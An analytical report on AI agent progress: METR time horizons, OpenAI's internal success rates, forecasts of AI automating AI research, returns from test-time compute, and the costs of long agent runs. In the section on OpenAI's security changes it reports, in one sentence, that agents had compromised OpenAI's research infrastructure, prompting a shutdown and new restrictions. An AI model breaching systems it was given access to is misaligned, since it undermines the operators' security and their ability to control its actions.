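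| METR's four-hour measurement | 15 times | 27 times |
| Extrapolated horizon, cut tenfold for expertise | 3.3 times | 4.1 times |
| Four-hour measurement, cut tenfold for expertise | 1.5 times | 2.7 times |

The bottom row favors the benchmark because it uses the largest expertise correction that Naam mentions and compares an older model's benchmark score with the work of newer agents. With a moderate correction of three, the extrapolated horizons would still be 11 and 14 times too long. So part of the gap probably comes from the difference between real work and METR's tasks.

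METR's researchers expected such a difference. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes the original study's list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. Automatic scoring tends to remove the need for value judgments, and the agent never has to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin also notes that when METR divided its tasks by how messy they were, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. He thinks that should have been the headline result. The models in that study are now at least a year and a half old, so the 30% ceiling is weak evidence about current agents, but it shows that messiness lowers success.

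Even a large gap might only mean a delay. If real tasks always lag benchmark tasks by a factor of 33, both horizons double at the same rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the 3.6 months per doubling reported in November, agents would handle real tasks as long as today's benchmark tasks in about 18 months. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth would quickly make up for even a hundredfold gap, so his case against the forecasts depends on a further claim, that the real-task horizon is also growing more slowly than the benchmark horizon.

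### Whether real tasks are improving more slowly

Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. A rough check is to fit METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's published rates for the two length groups, assuming that every task takes 2.8 hours in one group and 5.7 hours in the other, the groups' geometric midpoints.

| Month | Steepness *b* | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
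|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.0 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 0.66 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's recent trend but faster than its trend since 2019. The 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. OpenAI's data thus seem to support Naam at 80%, the success rate he chose, but much less at 50%.

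The 50% and 80% horizons diverge because the curve of success against task length became flatter. From March to October, the odds of success rose 3.6-fold on four-to-eight-hour tasks and 2.9-fold on two-to-four-hour tasks. If this pattern continues down to ten-minute tasks, agents gained least on the short tasks that determine the 80% horizon. That would limit their use without supervision, since most unsupervised work needs better than a 50% chance of success.

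But the 80% horizon here is far below the shortest task in the calculation, so small errors in the data can change it greatly. If agents' true success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks in March had been 11% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have been 22 minutes in March and would have fallen by October. If the rate had been 15%, the horizon would have been under six minutes in March and would have doubled about every four and a half months since, close to the benchmark trend. The 50% horizon is less sensitive, and its doubling time stays between about three and a half and seven months over the same range. OpenAI's full data include other length groups, which would allow a more precise estimate of the curve than these two do.

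With October's slope, if one request in ten were impossible as stated, the measured 80% horizon would be about a third of what it would be on the other requests. Naam's adjustment tries to remove this effect, and its result depends on the share of requests he treats as faulty. If the share of impossible requests and the slope both stayed constant, the measured horizon would be shorter but would grow at the same rate.

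OpenAI also tightened security between June and October. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used to run training and restored it with significant restrictions. In August it required researchers to run Astra, its most capable model, in more secure environments. An agent with less access, or a researcher using a weaker model, might fail at jobs that would have succeeded in June. OpenAI hasn't separated the effect of these restrictions from the models' abilities, and four months is a short time to measure growth.

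A slower trend at high reliability is plausible, since real requests contain ambiguities that a better model can't always resolve. A few more months of OpenAI's data, scored consistently, would test this much better than a comparison with an extrapolated benchmark.

### Tasks that need judgment

The judgment tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November are relevant to AI research, where much of the work is deciding what is worth doing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's account, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

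A likely explanation is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use when nobody can define success precisely or when success takes a long time to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended work didn't surprise him.

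These results suggest that a long horizon on checkable tasks doesn't imply a comparable horizon on tasks that need judgment. They don't yet show how fast models are improving, because the number of useful designs stays at zero until one is good enough to use, and models could improve a great deal before then. METR's researchers also write evaluations professionally and probably have high standards.

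OpenAI's interviews with its staff support this. High-level planning was still a minimal share of agents' output in August. The researchers who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher thought he was better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

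### Forecasts and what happened

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and growth at the 2019–2025 rate would have brought it to somewhat less than 20 by the end of the year. She set her median a little higher than that because growth might have sped up.

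Cotra withdrew the forecast the next month, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). METR had just estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. She didn't trust the exact number, but she noted that the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. She now guessed the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December takes about three doublings in ten months, so her revision assumes the faster recent pace will continue.

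GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had a reported horizon of about a working week, already at the top of her January range. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the best model would reach about 85 hours by the end of December. Her January forecast was clearly too low, and her February forecast may prove slightly too high. The comparison is loose because METR has changed its tasks since she made these forecasts.

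Cotra also doubted that horizons of several weeks would mean much. A typical one-hour task, such as finding one bug, is hard to divide among several people, but a team can usually split up a month-long project. If most long projects are bundles of tasks that take a week or two, then agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She expected this to work only partly, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. METR's present measure uses the time one person would need, so horizons could rise sharply once agents learn to divide work, even if each agent had become only modestly better at handling one connected task. One of her colleagues proposed measuring the time a large team would need instead.

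The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted much faster progress in its 2025 scenario, AI 2027. According to Naam, in the scenario's fast version, by late 2026 agents complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 they complete tasks that take people more than a year. A horizon of about a week is far shorter than that. Yet in November 2026 the group moved its forecasts earlier, and its members now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system that could take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, as saying his median had been around 2030.

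The change is based mainly on METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland concluded that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Measured task lengths can still be behind the scenario, partly because Anthropic's figures include internal models that the public can't use.

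Like the benchmark horizons, the index covers easily verified tasks, and METR cautioned that it might overstate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also said that growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate. METR added that the estimate might be too low if AI automates more of the research.

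Readers of the same report disagree about the date. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), thezvi found the acceleration unsurprising but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but this doesn't rule out other kinds of spending.

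Cotra's forecasts extended METR's curve. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that gains on checkable tasks will carry over to the judgment that research requires, and that nobody will deliberately slow development. OpenAI's success rates and METR's judgment tasks are both relevant to the first assumption, and so far they show agents improving quickly at the parts of research that are easiest to check.

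## What more computation at run time buys

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it answers or acts, rather than during training. METR measures time horizons on a generous token budget, and OpenAI's researchers can leave their agents working for hours. The same agents would do worse on smaller budgets, but how much worse depends on the job. Agents keep improving on some jobs as their budgets rise from a hundred thousand tokens to a hundred million, while on others tripling the computation makes no measurable difference. Much of this variation depends on whether the agent, or the software around it, can recognise a right answer.

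### Ways to spend the computation

The simplest way to use more computation at run time is to let the model write more before it answers. A reasoning model works through a problem in text, sometimes for tens of thousands of tokens, and then states its conclusion. Companies let customers control how much the model reasons through a setting usually called reasoning effort, with levels such as medium, high and extra high.

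The harness can also run the model on the same problem several times and keep one result. It might take the majority answer, test each candidate program, or have a model judge. If there is a checker, the harness can use it during the work as well, throwing out steps that fail and building on those that pass. In mathematics the checker can be a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it.

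An agent can also use its budget for more passes through its loop. Each pass brings in information that the model could not have produced by thinking, such as how a particular server responds to a request. The same number of tokens can go into one long run, which gives the agent time to find and fix its mistakes, or into several short ones, which allow a fresh start if the first run began badly.

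### How models learned to reason at length

Companies teach models to reason at length through reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. The model works on problems with known answers, writing out its reasoning up to a fixed limit. A program gives a reward if the final answer is correct, and the training algorithm makes the reasoning that earned rewards more likely in future. Habits such as rechecking a step or trying a different approach become more common if they lead to right answers more often, without anyone having to tell the model how to reason.

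During training, an attempt that runs past the limit earns no reward, so the model learns to finish in time. According to Wu and colleagues, when such a model gets a larger budget at run time, it may stop at about its usual length and leave the rest unused, or it may continue past the lengths it met in training and become wordy and repetitive. Trainers could raise the limit, but long attempts make training much more expensive, and some later problem would still need a higher one.

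Wu and colleagues got around this by having the model work in stages. It reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of a paragraph or two, discards the reasoning and continues from the summary. They trained a small open model with four billion parameters to work this way. On problems from a 2025 student mathematics tournament, its accuracy rose from 40% with 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% with 512,000, or about six percentage points per doubling. A harness that summarises an agent's history when it outgrows the context window uses the same idea.

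Interest in using test-time compute as a substitute for larger models goes back to 2024. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, summarise a 2024 result from Snell and colleagues: a small model given well-allocated extra computation can match a much larger one on problems that the small model already solves some of the time. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely available model that a company had trained to reason at length. That December it previewed o3, which scored about 76% on the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI test with six attempts at each puzzle. With about a thousand attempts at each, o3 scored about 88%, at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. The second run used about 170 times as much computation, so each doubling added less than two points on average.

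Those runs were remarkable at the time partly because they used tens of millions of tokens per puzzle. Evaluators now routinely give agents budgets of that size, and the agents use most of the tokens to act and correct their work in long loops, rather than to generate a thousand separate answers.

### Why repeated attempts gain less than the formula says

Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a perfect checker finds a correct answer whenever there is one. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

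1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 50%, at least one of seven attempts succeeds more than 99% of the time. Anyone with a checker would then be able to make a model almost perfectly reliable on tasks at its 50% horizon, for seven times the price.

But a model with a 50% success rate over a set of tasks may not have a 50% chance on each one. On METR's tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts can help only with the mixed third. If the model has an even chance on each of those tasks, its overall success rate on the first attempt is still 50%, but further attempts add much less than the formula predicts.

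| Attempts | If every task has a 50% chance | If a third always succeed, a third always fail and a third have a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 4 | 94% | 65% |
| 8 | More than 99% | 67% |

In the second case, the share of tasks solved levels off at two thirds. That limit isn't quite firm, because the tasks that always failed in METR's tests were attempted only six times each. An agent with a 5% chance of solving a task would fail all six attempts about 74% of the time, but it would have a 92% chance of solving the task at least once in fifty attempts. With a very large budget, an agent could probably solve some of the remaining third, but at a far higher price per task.

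The same thing happens with small models on short questions. *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, on 498 questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge. The model answered 86.5% correctly on a single attempt. By the formula, its chance of getting at least one of four attempts right would be above 99.9%, but it did so on only 91.9% of the questions, because when it got a question wrong once, it usually got it wrong all four times.

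### Choosing among the attempts

A correct answer among the candidates helps only if it is selected. Yang and colleagues split the final success rate into two factors, the chance that at least one candidate is correct and the chance that the selection rule then submits a correct one. They tested five inexpensive models on 350 tasks in mathematics, programming, office-style workflows and command-line work, and counted every model call against the budget, including those used for judging.

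Their programming results show how much the selection rule matters. Five models each wrote three programs for each of 100 contest problems, giving 500 cases. One rule keeps the program that passes the most of the few sample tests supplied with each problem. The other main rule asks the same model to read all three programs and pick one. The prediction in the second row applies the formula to each model's success rate on a single attempt.

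| Programming cases, out of 500 | Correct |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 419 |
| Formula's prediction for three attempts with a perfect checker | About 494 |
| At least one of three programs correct | 457 |
| Submit the program that passes the most samples | 453 |
| Model picks, but if it makes no usable choice, submit the first program | 437 |
| Model picks | 376 |

Letting the model judge did worse than making one attempt. Most of the loss came from judging calls that returned no usable choice, so the harness submitted nothing even when it already had a correct program. Falling back on the first program recovered 61 cases without extra computation. Using the samples did better still and came within four cases of the maximum. The result is stronger evidence of how easily a harness can waste computation it has already done than of whether models can judge code.

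The mathematics problems had no sample answers to test against. Judging with the same fallback gave 186 correct answers out of 292 and a majority vote gave 182, a difference that could easily be chance. One of the models, Qwen3-Next, wrote at least one right answer to 38 of the 60 problems but submitted a right answer to only 30. Lorup's small model also lost right answers in selection. Voting over four attempts used four times the tokens and raised its accuracy from 86.5% to 88.3%, while a perfect checker would have raised it to 91.9%.

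On the workflow and command-line tasks, none of the methods raised the models' average success rate. These agents act on a real environment, such as a set of apps, and a harness can't discard a bad attempt if the agent has already sent a message or deleted a file. Yang and colleagues therefore had the models write several plans, choose one and carry out only that plan. On the workflow tasks, this lowered the average success rate by more than four points. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reviewed its own work after every two steps, it completed 55 of 160 workflows, down from 78.

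The results for plans are weak evidence against planning, because two of the five models often failed to return a plan or a choice in the right format and never started the work. MiniMax M2.5 failed this way on 159 of 160 tasks. The self-review result is more convincing, and suggests that asking a model to review its own work without new information can lead it to abandon an approach that was working.

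Extra computation also did not close the gap with a stronger model on most tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 of the 60 mathematics problems in one attempt each, while the best cheaper model solved 52 with extra attempts. Opus led 148 to 82 out of 160 on workflows and 13 to 3 out of 30 on command-line tasks. The cheaper models matched it only in programming, where the samples provided a check.

### Longer reasoning

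More reasoning might improve a model's thinking, or it might just give the model time to finish. Lorup's study partly separates these effects. He gave Qwen3.5-9B up to 32,000 tokens of thinking on each of 1,276 hard problems, and it ran out on 213 of them. When he let those 213 attempts continue to 80,000 tokens, the model solved 32 more problems, which raised its overall accuracy from 73.2% to about 75.7%. The larger budget made no difference to the other 1,063 attempts because they had already ended.

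Lorup also interrupted the model every 2,048 tokens in each attempt and had it output its current answer. On the hard problems, 54% of the thinking came after the answer had changed for the last time. Stopping there would have saved those tokens, but there was no way to tell at that point that the answer was final. When Lorup stopped attempts as soon as three consecutive interim answers agreed, accuracy fell by between 2.4 and 9.2 points, depending on the set of questions.

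Training can remove some of the waste. Lorup trained the model further on its own shortest correct answers, and the new version used about a third fewer tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy at the 32,000-token limit. But when unfinished attempts could continue to 80,000 tokens, it solved 25 fewer hard problems than the original, 15 of them in competition mathematics. Training a model to be brief may therefore save money on ordinary questions but reduce its ability on the hardest ones.

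*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more thinking can do harm, using two open models from early 2025 on 60 competition problems with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model tried to finish early, the software added the word "Wait" and made it continue. The better model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 28.2% at 500 tokens, 53.8% at 8,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. The researchers read 80 cases in which a model had abandoned a correct answer, and in 54 of them it had explicitly reconsidered and rejected that answer.

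The flattening in these results is clear, but the decline is not, because 0.9 points on 60 problems is about half a problem. Forcing a model to continue past the point where it would have stopped might also cause the errors. To check this, Zhou and colleagues looked at long answers the model produced without forcing, and accuracy fell with length there too. But models tend to write more on harder problems, which would lower accuracy at greater lengths even if the thinking did no harm. Both models are also old by late-2026 standards.

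Newer models gain more from extra effort, at least on some puzzles. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Petri nets, diagrams in which markers move between places according to fixed rules. A question might ask for the fewest moves needed to bring three markers to a certain place, or whether the system can ever get stuck. Every question has an exact answer, and random guessing scores about 25%. The table shows accuracy on the hardest of three levels.

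| Model | Medium effort | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.3% | 59.8% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.1% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.6% | 55.0% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 28.0% | 34.4% |

As effort increased, GPT-5.6 Sol went from slightly better than guessing to the best score of any model. Claude Opus 5 stopped improving at high effort, and Grok 4.6 gained little at any level. The same effort label doesn't correspond to the same number of tokens across companies, so part of the difference may come from how many tokens each model uses at a given setting. Anyone who compares models at a single setting could therefore rank them wrongly.

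The models had no outside checker for these puzzles, but the rules are complete and explicit, so a model can use more computation to trace each move and test its conclusion against the diagram. Koussios and colleagues also found that, for a given model and question, longer answers were mostly no more likely to be right than shorter ones. The exception was the question about the fewest moves, where the model has to search for a path to a known target.

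### Decisions that more thinking doesn't settle

Long jobs include choices whose results appear only much later, such as which of two designs to build on. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well models make such choices. They collected records of agents working on software and machine-learning tasks and found points where two attempts at the same job diverged, or where one agent took a wrong turn and later corrected it. They cut each record off at that point and asked a model to choose between the two directions.

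This gave 502 questions, each with a known better answer. Pan and colleagues asked every question twice, with the options in a different order, and counted it as correct only if the model chose the better answer both times, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 59.7%. They also ran the test at three levels of reasoning effort. Going from the lowest to the highest lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and raised GPT-5.6 Luna's by 2.2.

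The models used the most tokens on choices where the deciding evidence would only come from substantial later work, and they got these wrong most often. Their average accuracy on them was 21%, compared with 62% when the deciding fact was already in the record. Extra thinking couldn't supply the missing evidence, but an agent with a larger budget could have obtained it by trying both directions and comparing the results, which is how the researchers knew the right answers. So the experiment shows a limit of extra reasoning, not of larger budgets in general.

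*InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lack of improvement in a clerical job. Agents had to file a few dozen loose records, such as notes from several meetings, in folders and subfolders. The score, out of 100, measures how closely the result matches the way the original source organised the records. The paper also tested one system, GPT-5.6 Terra running in OpenAI's Codex harness, with more computation.

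High reasoning effort changed the average score by −1.0 points, with a confidence interval from −3.0 to +0.7. This is a weak test of extra thinking, because the high setting used only 12% more tokens than the medium one. Running the job three times and taking a majority vote tripled the tokens and raised the score by 0.5 points. Scores on individual tasks differed by 5.9 points on average between identical runs. Using the answer key to choose the best of the three runs would have raised the average from about 64 to 69, but the agents had no way to identify the best run without it. The choice of model mattered far more. The best and worst of the nine models that Ou and colleagues tested differed by 27 points on average.

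### Agents with tens of millions of tokens

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most detailed results on large budgets. Until late 2025, its testers assumed that extra tokens rarely changed the outcome of a test, because agents lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the security company Irregular, reported that this assumption no longer held. AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens on each task and a tool that compressed their history to fit the context window. On about 8% of the tasks, the agents succeeded only after using more than 10 million tokens. Older models gained less from the same budgets.

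AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In its illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase takes 4.6 doublings, at a little over five points each. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would require a budget of 1.25 billion tokens.

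These tests had few repeated runs, and AISI couldn't fully separate the models' contribution from that of the software around them. AISI also pointed to METR results suggesting that the pattern may not hold for all software work. Its later paper, *More compute, more capability*, tested this on two sets of software tasks and found that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25%. The improvement on mathematics and academic questions was about 22%, with a limit of five million tokens.

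The institute explains the steady rise by how token use grows with human task length. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, it took the successful run by any agent that used the fewest tokens and compared that token count with the time a skilled person would need. Tokens grew as a power of human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. At an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times the tokens. A larger budget therefore lets agents finish some longer tasks. For example, a simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

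AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week of work billions. Those numbers grow much faster than the fitted exponent implies. An exponent of 1 would multiply token use by 60 between a minute and an hour, while the rule multiplies it by something closer to 1,000. The rule is probably too rough for planning a budget.

Because longer tasks take more tokens, a cap on the token budget shortens the measured time horizon. For the best recent models, AISI estimates an 80% horizon on cyber tasks of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million, or seven times the horizon for 20 times the tokens. The cap also slows the measured growth in horizons, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Among the best models of the past year, horizons grew about 60% faster when AISI measured them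 at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the smaller budget, which would fall to about three months if the same ratio applied.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain for the same reason that METR's highest figures are. In its earlier work, AISI kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens partly because models without it succeeded on so many tasks that the institute couldn't calculate a horizon. Even AISI's tests with the largest budgets may understate what agents can do. When it ran Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, the model was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. Evaluators who use a small budget to decide whether a model is dangerous could therefore miss abilities that an attacker with more money would find.

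A single long run isn't always the best use of a large budget, however. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rates each system against itself at other budgets on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. If a system makes ten independent attempts and keeps the best, it should beat a single attempt by the same system ten times out of eleven. Using ten times the budget this way should therefore gain exactly 400 points.

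All four systems improved across the whole range, but at the largest budgets each gained less than 400 points from a tenfold increase in budget. At those budgets, starting again several times and keeping the best result would have been a better use of the tokens than continuing one run. This assumes that somebody can identify the best result, which is the difficult part of many jobs.

### Open problems in mathematics

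Mathematics offers an unusually strict test of large budgets, because a proof assistant can check an answer that nobody knew in advance. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in the proof assistant Lean.

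In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a limit of $300 per attempt. Epoch AI also limits each attempt to 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems. Across further attempts that reportedly cost more than $220,000 in total, it solved five. A single pass through all 68 problems costs at most $20,400, so the further attempts cost more than ten times as much and solved two and a half times as many problems.

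These problems had resisted mathematicians, so even two solutions are a considerable achievement. The results also show that a perfect checker can't make up for a very low chance of success on each attempt. Lean rejects every wrong proof for free, but the model still has to write a correct one, and for most of the 68 problems it didn't do so at any reported level of spending. More of the problems can be solved, though, since people and AI systems had solved 17 of them by the end of October, according to Epoch AI.

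### Where the returns continue

More computation keeps helping longest on tasks where the agent can check whether it has succeeded. It can run code against tests, for example, or see whether an attack on a computer system got in. AISI found the strongest gains in code, cybersecurity and mathematics. It found none on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. An agent answering a medical question can't observe a patient or run a test, so it may have no good use for its remaining tokens.

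Two security tests in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) show that whether a larger budget helps depends on more than the subject. On Cybench, which consists of hacking exercises, agents succeeded more often as their budgets rose. On BOTS v1, in which agents investigate security incidents for a defending team, the runs that cost the most didn't necessarily score best, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the top score with less money and fewer tokens than some of its rivals. The difference might arise because a hacking exercise usually confirms success immediately, while an investigator reading logs often has to decide what happened without confirmation. The two tests differ in other ways too.

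A model can also check its own reasoning when the problem states all its rules and the model can retrace its steps, as with the Petri nets. Even then, more computation helps little once the model has settled on an answer or reached the limit of its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol reaches this point somewhere beyond extra-high effort, and Claude Opus 5 reaches it at high effort.

On jobs that depend on judgment, such as choosing a research direction or organising somebody else's files, the extra thinking and repeated runs tried so far have barely improved results. Better ways to check the work, such as tests, sample answers and expert reviewers, could change this by letting an agent identify its better attempts. Without them, a larger budget mostly produces more attempts, and the person who raised it still has to choose between them.

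## What a long run costs

The cost of running an agent usually grows faster than the number of steps it takes, because the software running the agent resends the whole history at every step. If a task that takes a person eight hours costs an agent 30 times as much as a task that takes a person one hour, raising the agent's budget may stop being worth the money well before the agent reaches the limit of its ability.

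### The arithmetic of rereading

If each pass adds *a* tokens to the history, counting both the tool's output and the model's own text, the model reads *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total over *n* passes. For example, a run of 200 passes that each add 2,000 tokens ends with a history of 400,000 tokens, but the model reads 40.2 million tokens along the way, about a hundred times as many. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists input to Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens, so the reading costs $161. With 400 passes it would cost $642.

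Few customers pay that much, because of prompt caching. The provider stores the values that the model computed for each token of the history and loads them on the next pass, so only the newest tokens need full processing. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store new text for five minutes. Rereading it costs a tenth of the input price on most Claude models and a twentieth on Opus 5.5, where it comes to $0.20 per million tokens.

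With caching, the 200-pass run stores 400,000 tokens for $2.00 and rereads 39.8 million for $7.96, about $10 in all. If rereading cost a tenth of the input price, the total would be about $18. These totals exclude output, which adds $2 at Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million tokens if the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each pass.

The table repeats the input calculation for other models. The prices for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol come from *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), a paper that lists the cost of the AI work used to produce it.

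| Model | Input price per million | Rereading price per million | 200 passes, no caching | 200 passes, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $322 | $12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $0.50 | $201 | $22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $161 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $0.20 | $80 | $9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.10 | $80 | $5 |

Fable 5.2 has four times the input price of GPT-6 Sol, but its bill with caching is only a third higher, so the advertised input price is a poor guide to the cost of a long run.

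Caching makes a run cheaper, but the cost still grows faster than the number of passes. On Opus 5.5, each pass in the example costs one cent to store the new text and one cent for output, however long the run has lasted. Rereading adds 0.04 cents for every earlier pass, so by pass 51 it costs as much as storage and output combined. A cached run of 400 passes costs about $36 for input, 3.6 times as much as a run of 200.

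Waiting for a person can undo much of the saving. If the agent stops for more than five minutes while someone approves an edit, the stored values expire and the harness has to store the whole history again. Near the end of the 200-pass run, that costs $2 instead of 8 cents. An engineer who took ten minutes to approve every pass would pay about $201 for input, more than with no caching at all. Anthropic also sells one-hour storage at twice the input price, which would prevent this and raise the original $10 to about $11.

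Some models also cost more to use on long texts. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, costs five times as much per token once a request exceeds 100,000 tokens. The example run exceeds that length on pass 51, which raises its input cost from 45 cents to about $2.10.

Rereading becomes the main expense only when a run is long. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured coding agents on five software tasks and priced the tokens at the rates for Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). Cached rereading made up 90% to 94% of the tokens but only 27% to 38% of the cost, while output was about 3% of the tokens and at least half of the cost. These agents reread 25 to 38 tokens for each one they wrote, compared with about 400 in the example, so their runs were probably much shorter.

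### Summaries and helpers

A harness can keep the curve close to a straight line by summarising the history whenever it reaches a set length. Suppose it replaces the history with a 10,000-token summary each time it reaches 100,000 tokens. The model then reads an average of about 55,000 tokens per pass, however long the run continues. Over 200 passes it reads 10.5 million tokens instead of 40.2 million.

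Summarising reduces the bill proportionally less than the number of tokens read, to about $5 on Opus 5.5, because it removes cheap cached tokens, while the model writes each summary at the full output price. The saving grows with the length of the run. At 400 passes, the input and summaries together cost about $10, compared with $36 without summarising.

The harness can also give parts of the job to sub-agents, separate agents that each start with a short history and send back only a result. Four sub-agents making 50 passes each read 10.2 million tokens together, a quarter of what one agent would read over 200 passes. Their input costs about $4, or $5 if each needs a 20,000-token briefing. In general, splitting a job equally among *k* sub-agents divides the rereading by *k*. The job must split into separate parts, though, because sub-agents that need the same files each add the cost of reading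 them. A lead agent also has to read and reconcile the results.

In practice, both techniques can raise the cost. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested them on agents that work with data and sorted those agents into three groups by behavior. The table shows a plain agent's cost per task and how many times higher it was with each technique.

| Group | Plain agent | Several agents sharing the work | Summarising the history |
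|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | $1.97 | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| Premature answerers | $0.18 | 4.0 times | 1.4 times |
| Early stoppers | $0.15 | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |

The direction of these results was the same whether the researchers priced all input at the full rate or all repeated text at the cached rate, probably because most runs were short. A 15-cent job never builds up enough history for rereading to become expensive, so the extra calls add cost and save almost nothing. The investigators, whose runs cost the most, had the smallest cost penalty from both techniques. These figures measure cost per task, not per correct answer, so the extra spending may have produced more correct answers.

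### Price per token and price per finished task

The cost that matters to a user is the cost of a finished job, including any failed attempts. If each attempt costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the user can recognise failures and retry with the same odds, the expected cost of a success is *C*/*p*. Cheaper tokens lower *C* only if the model doesn't use enough extra tokens to cancel the saving, and a model with a higher token price can cost less per finished job if it uses fewer tokens or fails less often.

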